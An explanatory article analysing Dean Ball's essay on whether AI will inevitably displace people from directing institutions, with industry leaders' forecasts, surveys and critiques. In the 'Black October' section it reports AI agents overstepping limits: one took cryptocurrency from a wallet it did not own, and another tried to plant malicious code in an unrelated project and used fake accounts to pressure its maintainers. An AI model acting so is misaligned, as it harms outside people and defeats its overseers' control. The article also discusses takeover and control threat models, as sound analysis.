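# Dean Ball's "The Silent Consensus": Will AI Take Over Human Institutions?

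## What is "The Silent Consensus", and who wrote it?

*The Silent Consensus* is an essay about AI and the future of human institutions by Dean Ball, Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI published it on its website on 18 November 2026. Ball says the AI industry shares an unspoken belief, the "silent consensus" of the title, that machines will inevitably replace people as the force directing society. He rejects that belief and thinks people can use ever more capable AI while keeping control of their institutions.

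An institution here means a lasting organisation or set of rules through which people act together, such as a company, legislature, government agency or court. A county court, for example, goes on hearing disputes long after its first judges have died. Ball is concerned with who will steer institutions, which is a separate question from how useful AI is to the people who work in them.

Ball first presented the argument in a lecture at Harvard University on Thursday 22 October 2026, part of the Vik-Bailey Lecture series run by the university's Government department, and later adapted the talk into the essay. The Harvard Crimson reported on the lecture four days later in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The published text keeps the form of a talk. Ball begins by thanking the audience for coming, and he describes the events of October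 as happening "as we speak", although the essay came out in the second half of November. Some of the wording changed. According to the Crimson, Ball said at Harvard that critical software flaws were coming to light "seemingly every hour", but the matching sentence in the essay is calmer and omits that phrase. The Crimson's quotations are therefore good evidence of what Ball said in the lecture, but weaker evidence of what he published.

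In a note above the essay, Ball states that the views are his own and not necessarily those of OpenAI or its other employees. He included a similar notice in the blog's first post, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), and said there that it would generally apply to the blog's other authors too. The essay therefore doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, but Ball is a senior employee whose job is to advise the company on the essay's subject, and he works in the industry he is criticising.

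### Ball's route to OpenAI

Ball worked at think tanks and in government before OpenAI hired him. He has a history degree, and early in his career he worked at the Manhattan Institute, the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation and Stanford's Hoover Institution, where he managed research for state and local governments. By the time he joined OpenAI, he was already familiar with the essay's theme. In the *Biography* on his website, he gives his field as technological change, "institutional evolution" and the future of governance. He also writes Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI, and has published a paper that applies the ideas of the political philosopher Michael Oakeshott to the "singularity", the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence advances beyond what humans can foresee.

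Ball's best-known work is America's AI Action Plan, which President Trump announced in July 2025. Ball was its main staff drafter as a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described him as a vocal critic of both the industry and the government. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, profiled him in a series titled *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

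Ball discussed the plan on the Cognitive Revolution podcast shortly before he started at OpenAI, in an episode titled *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He explained that he had written it both for the officials of 2025 and for the same officials a little later, after events had led them to take powerful AI more seriously. He hoped that they would then reread it and see more in it. He also conceded that it reads more like some three dozen separate objectives than a single strategy. "The Silent Consensus" can be read as an attempt to supply what the plan lacked, a view of where its measures are supposed to lead.

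Ball announced his move on 18 June 2026 in a newsletter post, *That Untravell'd World*, and gave 6 July as his first day. He stayed on at his previous employer, the Foundation for American Innovation, as a nonresident senior fellow. His reason for moving was that he could no longer think clearly about frontier labs from the outside. A frontier lab is a company that builds frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. The strongest model that a chatbot subscription buys today is an example, but it will no longer be frontier AI once a clearly stronger one comes out. Ball told Axios that the frontier lab is "a new kind of institution under the sun". On the podcast he called it a new centre of political and economic power, and compared its arrival to the birth of modern finance in the Dutch Republic and Britain.

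### The Strategic Futures team and its blog

OpenAI created the Strategic Futures team to shape its policy on frontier AI and, as Axios reported, its internal governance. A separate group, Global Affairs, handles lobbying under Chris Lehane. Ball said on the podcast that his team would look six to twelve months ahead and work closely with technical staff on what coming models will be able to do. One practical reason he gave for working inside OpenAI is that a lab can use a new model internally, for instance to speed up its research, before the public knows about it, and laws that take effect only when a model is released do not cover that use. Ball expects a growing share of the important decisions to be made in this period before release.

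He also told his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, that he would keep an independent public voice. Labenz added that OpenAI had not asked to review the episode or seen it before its release. This is some evidence that the essay's disclaimer is more than a formality, though it dates from before Ball started the job.

The team's blog, Intelligence Age, opened on 20 August 2026. The team changed its name to avoid confusion with the AI Futures Project, an unrelated non-profit. In the launch post, Ball wrote that the team's overarching question is how a free society should change so that individuals keep their rights and agency as AI transforms the world. Specialists classify this question as one of "concentration of power". Ball considers this the largest and most serious category of long-run AI risk, because rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and AI may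 free them from that need. He also listed principles for the team's work, and one of them anticipates the essay by saying that human institutions should keep the leading role in directing world affairs.

### "Black October"

Ball gave his lecture on 22 October, the day after the maintainers of PHP released urgent fixes for two critical flaws in it. PHP is a programming language that runs on roughly 70% of websites, including Wikipedia. According to an Associated Press explainer, ABC News' *What to know about the AI-detected security hole* (2026), an attacker could take control of a web server remotely, without a password, and then steal data, alter it or use the server to attack others. Site owners were advised to install the fixes at once or shut their sites down. Some government services in the United Kingdom, Finland and Japan were disrupted as a result.

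AI systems had helped to find the flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, posted on 21 October, reported that researchers at Calif had identified one of them with its model GPT‑5.6 Sol, and that the security company Wiz had independently discovered both. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, admitted that the weaknesses had been known since at least 2024. Work on a repair had stalled, partly because nobody saw a practical way to exploit them, and the foundation called the delay "a structural failure". Wiz's explanation, reported in Axios by Scribner (2026) in *Black October*, was that an attack required complex technical work, which AI had helped researchers to work out. On these accounts, AI helped to show that a flaw experts had put aside was dangerous.

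OpenAI also led the two-month effort to prepare defences before the flaws became public, so Ball's employer was involved in both the discovery and the response. His summary in the essay is close to the company's: frontier AI systems found the flaws, and their disclosure was part of an urgent effort to make software safer. This is fair for PHP, but the defenders' head start was short. On the day of the release, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had seen no attacks that used the flaws. According to Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, the agency added them to its list of flaws under active attack five days later and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems.

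The name "Black October", which Ball borrows in the essay, was very new. On the day of the lecture, Scribner reported that security professionals were using it for the recent run of attacks because of their number and the level of risk. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, counted 25 names for the wider flood of AI-found flaws, from "Vulnpocalypse" to "Software Beirut", and recorded a US official's complaint that unserious names make a serious threat harder to act on. Writers have used "Black October" for different things. Ball applies it to the disclosure of flaws. Scribner and Lake include break-ins and data leaks, and Lake adds incidents in which AI systems did things that nobody had authorised.

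Those last incidents involved AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. Asked to arrange a weekend away, an agent would compare trains, choose one and pay for the ticket, while a simple chatbot would only offer suggestions. Criminals can use agents as tools, and the Crimson noted that a hacker had used them earlier in October to breach more than a hundred company websites. But an agent can also go wrong with no criminal involved. Lake describes an OpenAI research agent that needed to pay fees to finish a coding task and took cryptocurrency from a wallet it did not own. The tokens came from a test network and had little real value. In a worse case in July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model could not solve a challenge within the rules. It tried to slip malicious code into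 an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the project's volunteers to accept it, but they refused.

Anthropic called that episode a serious alignment failure. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. If an assistant is asked to free up its owner's afternoon and cancels a hospital appointment, it has followed the instruction but not done what the owner intended. The agent with the borrowed wallet went wrong in a similar way. Alignment is only part of keeping people in charge, because even with a perfectly obedient system, it still matters whose orders it obeys and how much people choose to hand over to it.

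### Why Ball looked past the emergency

Ball then told his audience that this was not his subject. In the essay, he explains that such emergencies will keep coming. Finding software flaws is a "dual-use" capability, useful to both defenders and attackers, and it is the one AI systems have reached now. Ball expects them to reach another soon, and people will again have to rush to put it to good use before someone misuses it. These efforts will overlap, he thinks, and much of AI policy will take shape amid the confusion. He was blunter at Harvard, where he predicted that much of frontier AI governance "will be built in a state of crisis".

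The PHP case shows the danger in this. If an office has until Thursday to repair a few hundred servers, nobody there will spend the week asking whether AI systems should decide the agency's cases in ten years. Yet the tools and habits the agency adopts in a hurry may partly settle that question. Ball grants that such long-term questions seem "abstract and airy" beside the urgent ones, but he thinks they matter, and he devoted the rest of the lecture to them.

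His forecast of further emergencies has held up so far, at least in its weaker form. By 18 November, the day the essay appeared, Hendrix and Faler could report a major new flaw in Java, another widely used programming language. They could also report a string of outages at organisations including Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which suggested that hasty repairs were breaking things. These problems were part of the existing emergency, though. Ball's stronger prediction is that a different capability will bring its own emergency, and four weeks was too short a time to test that. The existing emergency may also have been easing, since Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, saw signs in early November that the flood of AI-prompted repairs had peaked.

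Ball prefers to look further ahead, towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess. A system that also gave better tax advice than the best accountant and better diagnoses than the best doctor would be much closer. Ball told his Harvard audience that researchers largely agree that AI will eventually exceed human intelligence and capabilities, and that models would then be better suited than people to run companies and governing bodies.

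## What does the essay argue?

Ball accepts that AI will probably come to outperform people. He says most of the AI industry concludes from this that machines will end up directing society whether or not anyone wants them to, and he rejects that prediction. People would lose what he calls "primacy", the condition in which they, rather than AI systems, direct political, economic and social institutions. For example, a hospital board that asks an AI system for a budget and then changes it still has primacy, but the board starts to lose it if it has to accept the system's budget because none of its members can judge it.

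Ball's argument combines factual claims, forecasts and value judgments, and each needs its own kind of support. For example, a count of jobs can't show that people ought to stay in charge, and believing they ought to doesn't show that they will. The first step of the argument appears in both the published essay and the lecture. The other steps come from the Harvard Crimson's report of the lecture.

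| Step in Ball's argument | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Governments are making AI policy in a state of crisis, and more crises will come | Factual claim and forecast |
| The industry has no positive vision of how institutions will work alongside AI | Factual claim, with the value judgment that it needs one |
| AI will exceed human ability and will then be better suited to run companies and governing bodies | Forecast, which Ball attributes to researchers |
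| The industry accepts this future as inevitable, though not as good | Factual claim about what people believe |
| People should not forfeit their primacy | Value judgment |
| The loss of primacy is not inevitable | Forecast about what remains possible |
| Joblessness and disempowerment lag behind what believers would have predicted | Factual claim, resting on a guess about past expectations |
| If autonomous AI companies beat human ones, much of liberalism may have to go | Conditional forecast |
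| People can use AI to expand their abilities and keep control | Forecast about what is possible, and an appeal |

### The crisis and the missing vision

The lecture and the essay open with slightly different forecasts. At Harvard, Ball expected incidents like October's to worsen "in severity, scale, and speed". In the essay, he predicts a series of emergencies, each caused by a new dual-use capability. Either forecast could come true without the other. For example, break-ins by AI agents might become rarer even as AI makes it easier to design a dangerous virus. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ball called the use of AI in bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously".

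In the same interview, Ball told Wiblin that government in a democracy "is sort of meant to be reactive", because the people should have an impulse first and the government should then respond. This seems to conflict with his complaint about crisis-driven policy. The two positions are compatible, though, if Ball wants officials to have a sense of direction in advance, not a body of law. They would still respond to each emergency, but with some idea of the society their responses should create.

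Ball told the Harvard audience that the AI industry lacks "a positive vision for our institutional future." The essayist Ruxandra Teslo (2026) made much the same complaint in *Handing over humanity*, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. Since the makers of AI themselves warn that it might kill everyone, she had expected a clearer account of the good future they were taking that risk for.

Ball sketched parts of a vision in the August post that launched his team's blog. He wrote that human institutions should keep primacy, though they may have to change so much that they would look "alien to us today". He expects AI to change companies as deeply as the railway did when it gave rise to the modern managerial corporation. The comparison suits his case because people were still in charge after salaried managers took over much of the work of running large firms. But the silent consensus concerns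 a technology that might do a manager's job better than the manager, and the railway could not do that job at all.

His wording in the post also leaves open how much human direction he has in mind. A "human institution" could be one that people run, or one that people founded and legally own while AI systems make nearly all its decisions. The second kind might well seem alien to us today, and an adherent of the silent consensus could accept it without giving up any part of that view. Ball's rejection of a "forfeiture of human primacy" at Harvard makes sense only if he means institutions that people run.

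### The silent consensus as an argument

Ball said the belief is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. Teslo met a man who works at one of the big AI labs and who told her that he expected an AI, with luck a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he could see no alternative after superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point". His remark combines the reluctance and resignation that Ball describes, though one unnamed man is no evidence of how common the belief is.

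Ball's reported summary leaves out a step needed to turn the intuition into an argument. He moves from the claim that AI will be better suited to run institutions to the claim that AI will run them. But being better suited to a position doesn't guarantee getting it, and the most capable candidate for mayor often loses the election.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that would fill this gap. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without any seizure of power. The paper attributes this loss to competition, because decision-makers at every level come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". For example, one freight company might wait for a manager to approve each price change while its rival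 lets an AI system set prices by the minute. If the rival wins enough customers this way, the slower company must copy it or close, whatever its manager thinks about human primacy.

With this step added, the silent consensus becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will come to outperform people at nearly all intellectual work.
2. AI that can do this will be better suited than people to run companies and governing bodies.
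3. Competition will put whatever is better suited in charge, because organisations that keep people in control will lose to organisations that do not.
4. Nobody can stop AI from reaching that level, or stop the competition that follows.
5. Therefore, machines will inevitably replace people as the force directing society.

Ball's summary contains premises 1 and 2 and the conclusion. The argument needs premise 4 because the conclusion contains the word "inevitably". Without premise 4, the most that follows is that machines will take over unless somebody intervenes. Kulveit and colleagues give a warning of this kind. They see a substantial risk that competition will disempower people, and they call for technical research and new approaches to governance to reduce it. They therefore hold something close to premise 3 but reject premise 4.

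All four premises are factual claims about what will happen or what people can prevent, so Ball does not refute the argument by saying "I despise the silent consensus" and "I detest the sense of inevitability". The man whom Teslo met already disliked the future he predicted, and to change his mind Ball would have to give him some reason to think it avoidable.

### What Ball grants and what he denies

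Ball grants premise 1. According to Wiblin's summary of their interview, he thinks it very likely that some form of superintelligence will arrive in under twenty years. He also seems to grant premise 2. He presented it at Harvard as the view of most researchers, and the Crimson quoted no remark in which he disputed it. He begins to disagree at premise 3, saying that believers have overestimated how quickly AI will displace people. He denies premise 4 because he thinks people can choose to use AI without surrendering control to it.

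Others would reject an earlier step. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, shares Ball's dislike of the conclusion. "Handoverism" is the view that humanity should, or will have to, entrust its future to AI. Mowshowitz argues that most AI companies and their leaders know a handover is a bad solution but have no better one. He considers the alternatives he has seen either worse or too unstable to last. The only way he knows to avoid both a handover and something at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI.

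Ball concedes that superintelligence may come within twenty years, so he can't answer this argument by saying it will never arrive. His position requires people to keep control of systems more capable than they are for as long as those systems exist. Mowshowitz argues that the arrangements he knows of look unstable to him, which doesn't show that every possible one would collapse. But Ball still needs to describe one that would hold.

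Ball explains why he rejects the outcome more clearly than why he thinks it can be avoided. He wrote in the launch post that no amount of scientific progress or economic growth is worth sacrificing long-run individual autonomy. He takes this view because he fears that AI will free rulers from needing the public's cooperation. A state that drew its revenue from data centres instead of wages could keep holding elections while voters lost their bargaining power.

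In the launch post, Ball worries mostly about a few people using AI to dominate everyone else, which is a somewhat different danger from the one in the essay's title. The silent consensus is about machines taking over the direction of society from people altogether. A dictator with an automated army would preserve human primacy in the literal sense, because a human would still be in charge. Ball plainly doesn't want that, since the same post calls for a balance of power in which "no single actor, or small set of actors, can dominate the rest". His rejection of the silent consensus therefore covers only part of what he values, because he wants people to keep control of AI and wants that control to be widely shared.

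### From "not yet" to "not inevitable"

Ball's only reported evidence against inevitability is the pace of change so far. He said that if someone had described today's AI systems to a believer in the silent consensus five or ten years ago, the believer would probably have expected far more joblessness than there is today, and would have expected human disempowerment in general to be "much further along".

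Ball's use of joblessness as a measure of who directs society follows from his theory of power. If rulers have had to bargain with their people because they needed the people's labour, then mass unemployment would be a sign that the bargain was failing. But the measure can miss a good deal. A benefits officer who approves whatever an AI system recommends still counts as employed, although she no longer really makes the decisions.

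The comparison also rests on Ball's guess about what believers would have predicted if someone had described today's systems to them, and he hedges it with "probably". A forecast that someone wrote down in 2018 would be a better test.

Even if the labour figures fully support Ball, they would refute only predictions of a rapid takeover. Someone could still believe that "machines will inevitably replace people", because that claim sets no date. Even Ball's phrase "much further along" is consistent with replacement that is under way but behind schedule.

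An example with invented numbers shows how much the delay can prove. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to a fast handover of institutions to AI, 40% to a slow one and 20% to none. Suppose too that today's level of joblessness had a 10% chance of occurring if the handover was going to be fast, and a 90% chance otherwise. Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies each starting figure by the matching chance and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The chance of a fast handover falls to about 7%, while the chance of a slow one rises to 62% and of none to 31%. Ball's evidence helps his case, because it raises the chance of avoiding a handover by about half. But a slow handover is still twice as likely as none, because today's joblessness was equally likely in both cases.

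To tell those two futures apart, Ball needs to know why the change has been slow and whether the cause will last. Only a lasting cause would support the claim that the outcome is avoidable. Some causes would probably fade. Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, and they keep supervisors to catch errors that later systems may not make. Others might persist however good AI became, such as a law that requires a human judge, or customers who insist on dealing with a person.

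The evidence also comes too early to test premise 3, which is about what happens once AI is better suited than people to run institutions. Ball places that moment in the future. Companies that keep human managers today, while those managers are still better at the job, do not show what the same companies will do once AI is better.

Ball may have filled some of this gap in his lecture, since a news report preserves a speaker's conclusions better than his reasons. According to OpenAI's one-line description, the essay examines "how people can retain control of their institutions", and an explanation of how they can do so would be directly relevant to premise 4.

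Ball could also make a better argument than the slow pace of job losses. Teslo noticed that the man from the AI lab talked about the end of human control as casually as if he were stating a fact about the tides. Unlike the tides, the future of AI depends partly on what AI companies do, and on Ball's account their staff think the matter is closed. An engineer who is sure that humans will lose control anyway has little reason to spend a year on tools that let people overrule a system. If enough engineers think this way, they make that loss of control more likely. This is a good reason to detest the sense of inevitability, and it counts against premise 4 because it shows that the result depends partly on human decisions. It doesn't refute premise 3, because a company that gives up the belief still has to compete with companies that haven't.

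### The concession and "a man expanded"

Ball told the Harvard audience that he would be proved wrong if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors. In that case, he thinks "many foundational tenets of liberalism" may have to be abandoned. Liberalism here means the political tradition of individual rights, private property and government by consent, which includes most American conservatives as well as self-described liberals.

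The remark could mean that people would have to restrict free competition to stay in charge, giving up one liberal principle to save others. It could also mean that government by consent would lose its practical basis, because rulers could live off the output of AI companies and would no longer need the public's cooperation. The second meaning is closer to the theory of power in the launch post, but the first is also consistent with the reported remarks.

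On either meaning, Ball has conceded that premise 3 might be true. His position is then narrower than his rhetoric. He is arguing that human primacy can survive as long as organisations under human direction can compete with organisations without it, or as long as people are willing to change the rules of competition. Whether AI companies could win that competition is an empirical question, and we can't answer it from the slow growth of unemployment so far.

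The concession is harder to set aside because Ball also believes, according to Wiblin's summary, that the agricultural revolution probably worsened human health and wellbeing. Farming nevertheless spread across most of the world. One common explanation is that farmland feeds more people than the same area of wild country, so farming communities outgrew their neighbours even if their members were shorter and sicker, and without anyone having to want the overall result. If this explanation is right, Ball already accepts one case in which a way of life prevailed although it left people worse off, which is how AI would prevail according to the silent consensus.

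Ball ended the lecture with an appeal, arguing that people can use AI to expand their abilities and "interrogate the world with new verve and ferocity". They can become "a new kind of man, not a transhuman, but a man expanded". A transhuman is someone whom technology has altered beyond ordinary human limits, for instance with brain implants. Ball's "man expanded" is still an ordinary person, but one who can do more than before. For example, a town councillor could use AI to work through a 900-page budget and then argue with the finance department about what she found.

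She also shows what premise 4 leaves out, because she has used AI and kept her authority. But she made that choice as an individual, and the silent consensus is a claim about whole institutions and the competition between them. People who have each chosen to expand their abilities may still work for companies that lose business whenever they wait for a human decision. In the launch post, Ball acknowledged that no single company, industry or society could settle these questions and that humanity would have to do so collectively.

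## Do AI companies really expect machines to take charge?

Ball's complaint is about what other people in his industry believe, so it fails if he has described them wrongly. The belief has three parts, and people can accept one without the others:

- AI will surpass people at most work.
- AI will therefore direct companies, governments and other institutions.
- Nothing can prevent this.

Adherents of the silent consensus accept all three statements. An accountant who is sure that software will soon do her job better than she does, but still expects the partners of her firm to go on choosing its clients, is not one of them. Neither is a colleague who expects software to take over the partners' decisions too, but thinks that a law could stop it.

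### Will AI surpass people?

The leaders of the big AI companies come closest to agreement on this question, and OpenAI made the prospect its official goal years ago. Its Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, an organisation that tests AI models, dates this wording to 2018 and also cites a 1997 definition, which required systems to be "usable" in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The word "usable" implies a user, but OpenAI's definition doesn't mention one, and economically valuable work includes running a company.

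The Charter still doesn't commit OpenAI to putting machines in charge. The word "most" in its reference to work could exclude jobs such as chairing a board. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", which leaves open who will be in charge, since people can benefit from things they couldn't direct themselves, as patients do from surgery.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects the Charter's goal to be met soon. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* summarises a speech in India in which he said early superintelligence could appear within a few years. He added that data centres might hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028, but granted that he could be wrong about all this. He has also imagined AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in today's economy. Fortune contrasted that estimate with the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario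 Amodei, who believes AI will beat people "in almost everything" by 2027.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, estimated in 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, announced that November that the company would pursue what he called "humanist superintelligence". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, predicted in July 2026 that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. The five men disagree about dates and how much work AI will take over, but none of them expects it to stay below human level.

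All of them also sell AI, and forecasting that it will become enormously capable helps sales. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses the industry's "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. If he is right, their public forecasts may be bolder than their private ones. Leaders have less incentive to forecast that customers will lose control of their lives, so such a forecast is better evidence of what they believe.

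### Will AI direct institutions?

Musk has openly predicted that machines will take charge. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported his view that the idea of humans once managing an economy will seem quaint. A year later he went further, saying in The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) that humans would no longer be in control in ten years and predicting an "age of amazing abundance". Ball describes people who dislike the future they foresee, but Musk sounds fairly cheerful about it.

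Altman has said something similar about his own company. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded in October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen assumed that AI would run only parts of OpenAI. "No, the whole thing," Altman replied. He said it would be to his shame if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive, and that an AI would "clearly" do his job much better someday. When Cowen asked how soon AI might do 85% of the running of a large division, Altman said in a small single-digit number of years.

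Cowen objected that a chief executive is also a public figure. Altman suggested that he could keep the public role while the AI made the decisions. This arrangement is very close to what Ball says the industry expects. But the people Ball describes are resigned to the change, whereas Altman was asking how OpenAI could "accelerate" it.

Altman expected the handover to be delayed because other people trust a person more than an AI, "even if that's irrational". He said they will want a human doctor even when the AI doctor is better. Improvements in AI would not remove this possible cause of delay, but Altman did not say that it would prevent a handover.

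Altman can want an AI to run OpenAI and people to stay in control without contradicting himself, because an AI chief executive could still answer to a human board with the power to dismiss it. But the board would stay in control only if it could tell when the AI was running the company badly.

### Altman's trillion AIs

A year after his talk with Cowen, and one week after Ball's lecture, Altman spoke to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, about how people and superintelligence might live together. In the interview, Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), he said he would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion. According to *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter post on the interview, Altman thinks society is robust because many people check one another and work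 together. He had feared that AI would lead instead to one centralised mind, but now sees more promise in teams of AI agents that check and compete with one another.

In Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), a Chinese selection from the interview, Altman also explained how people might keep such systems safe. He expects sandboxes, or sealed-off computer environments, to hold powerful models for a time. After that, developers can watch a model's reasoning and internal activity for signs of deception. Eventually, they will need to be confident that the model does what its operators intend and always leaves people in control of the future. He added that people should not have to live on a basic income while a small group in San Francisco decides where humanity is going.

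A trillion AIs would be more than 120 for every person alive. Parekh thinks having so many would protect us, because any one of them would be as unlikely to take over the world as one human is today. This is a good answer to the fear of a single machine ruler, but the silent consensus doesn't require one. A thousand AI-run banks could check one another's books scrupulously without any person having a say in what they did, and competition among them would push out any bank that waited for its human managers.

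Altman's picture therefore depends on people continuing to do some of the checking, and he relies on alignment to ensure that they do. Nobody has yet aligned AI that well. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, lists faithfulness to human intent and support for human agency among its five values. As Parekh notes, the company admits that its models do not yet fully follow the spec.

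Having many AIs also gives little protection if they are too alike. Altman told Cowen he worried about models taking over by accident. If the whole world talks to one model, it may gradually persuade everyone of something without intending to, and a trillion copies of that model would have the same effect as one.

### Can anything prevent it?

The leaders disagree most about this, partly because some are talking about the arrival of superintelligence and others about what follows it. Amodei wrote of AI in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would require coordination. Suleyman wants superintelligence to remain subordinate to people, and Microsoft has since drafted a code of conduct that ranks human control above capability.

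Of the five leaders, Musk comes closest to holding all three beliefs, yet Fortune reports that he wants rival labs to review one another's frontier models before release, with government as the last resort. This suggests he thinks such measures can make a difference. But he may hope to influence how AI treats people after they have lost control, which is compatible with the silent consensus.

According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), Altman worries that AI will become so capable that people lose control of it, but also that efforts to avoid this will concentrate power in a few companies, models or individuals. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that in October he told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. People who discuss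 several endgames don't think only one is possible. But this one would stop a race between AI companies by putting one of them in charge, which shows why Mowshowitz finds the known alternatives to a handover no better than the handover itself.

Chief executives are a small part of the industry. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed a podcast guest who had written a scenario of drastic change through AI. The guest said that many people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expect something like it, but that opinion inside the companies is divided. Josh Achiam of OpenAI said at an OpenAI forum that he had come to see safety as partly a matter of "negotiation with society as a whole about what counts as acceptable risk", which implies that he doesn't regard the outcome as settled.

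On this evidence, the leaders are close to a consensus that AI will surpass people. Musk also believes it will direct institutions, and Altman has applied that idea to his own company. There is no consensus that nothing can be done. The word "silent" doesn't fit very well, because Musk and Altman said these things in public. Altman told Collison that the public has heard the industry promise a future in which people have no job and "no ability to have control", and he blamed the industry for explaining itself badly.

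Ball could reply that interviews are a poor way to find an unspoken belief. A chief executive who privately expected people to lose control would have good reasons not to tell customers or the US Senate. The reply is fair, but it makes Ball's claim hard to test. If leaders' admissions count as evidence for the consensus and their denials are put down to discretion, no interview could count against it. Anonymous answers from the companies' employees would be a better test.

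### What the surveys measured

Two surveys from 2026 bear indirectly on this question. Anthropic polled its own employees and US adults in August and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differ mainly in how much they expect it to improve. The staff figure covers only employees of one company who chose to answer.

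In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers to a much more demanding question, which it had put to an outside panel in April and May. The panel estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals, those better than nine in ten of their colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions, said 2047. Both dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, so estimates that included the chance of it coming later or never would be later still.

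The two results are compatible. AI could make one great discovery in chemistry long before it surpassed the best tax lawyers, editors and air traffic controllers, so the same person could expect the first by 2030 and the second by 2050. The surveys suggest that people inside one leading company are much more confident in AI's future ability than the public is, and that many specialists elsewhere think AI will need about 25 years to outdo people at office work in general.

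Neither survey measures what people expect AI to control, or whether they think anyone can prevent it. An employee who answered "yes" to the question about a Nobel-level discovery might picture AI proposing experiments and a professor deciding which to fund. To test for Ball's consensus, a pollster would have to ask whether AI will direct most large companies and governments by some date, whether the respondent would welcome this, and whether governments could stop it if they tried. People who share the silent consensus would answer yes, no and no. Anyone who would welcome AI control would belong with those who are glad to see AI succeed humanity, and Ball would need a different argument for them.

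### AI as a normal technology

Some scholars reject the forecast that the rest of the argument depends on. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products within organisations. They expect adoption to take decades because working habits, rules and organisations change slowly.

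Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A system may be very good at solving problems but have no access to a bank account, a factory or a court's authority unless somebody grants it. They expect much human work to shift to controlling AI, by specifying what a system should do and checking the results, just as factory workers came to operate the machines that replaced manual labor. Companies would have a commercial reason to keep these workers, because poorly controlled AI would make expensive mistakes. On this view, AI can surpass people at many tasks without coming to run institutions.

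In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, published in May 2026, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a related case about government, arguing that AGI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They trace the present debate to the science fiction of the 1990s, especially that of Vernor Vinge, who urged people to prepare for the singularity. They call it a scandal that this dream still shapes the discussion. If they are right, the silent consensus comes largely from novels that AI researchers read when they were young. That might explain why people in the industry share an intuition they seldom argue for, though the intuition could still be correct.

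AI has improved very quickly since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. Altman told Collison that OpenAI had spent about $10 million on computing power for a single proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. He expected to be able to repeat it a year later for a hundredth of the cost. This progress is strong evidence against the view that AI's abilities would soon level off. It is weaker evidence against a forecast of slow adoption, because we can infer little from a mathematical proof about when an insurer will let AI settle claims without supervision.

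The commercial argument for human control is less secure, because it holds only as long as AI makes mistakes that people can catch. Once a supervisor introduces more errors than she corrects, the insurer saves money by removing her.

Narayanan and Kapoor share Ball's confidence that people can stay in charge, but much of theirs comes from doubting that AI will become superintelligent in the sense the companies mean. Ball does expect superintelligence, so he has the harder task of defending that confidence on other grounds.

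### Does Ball's job weaken his case?

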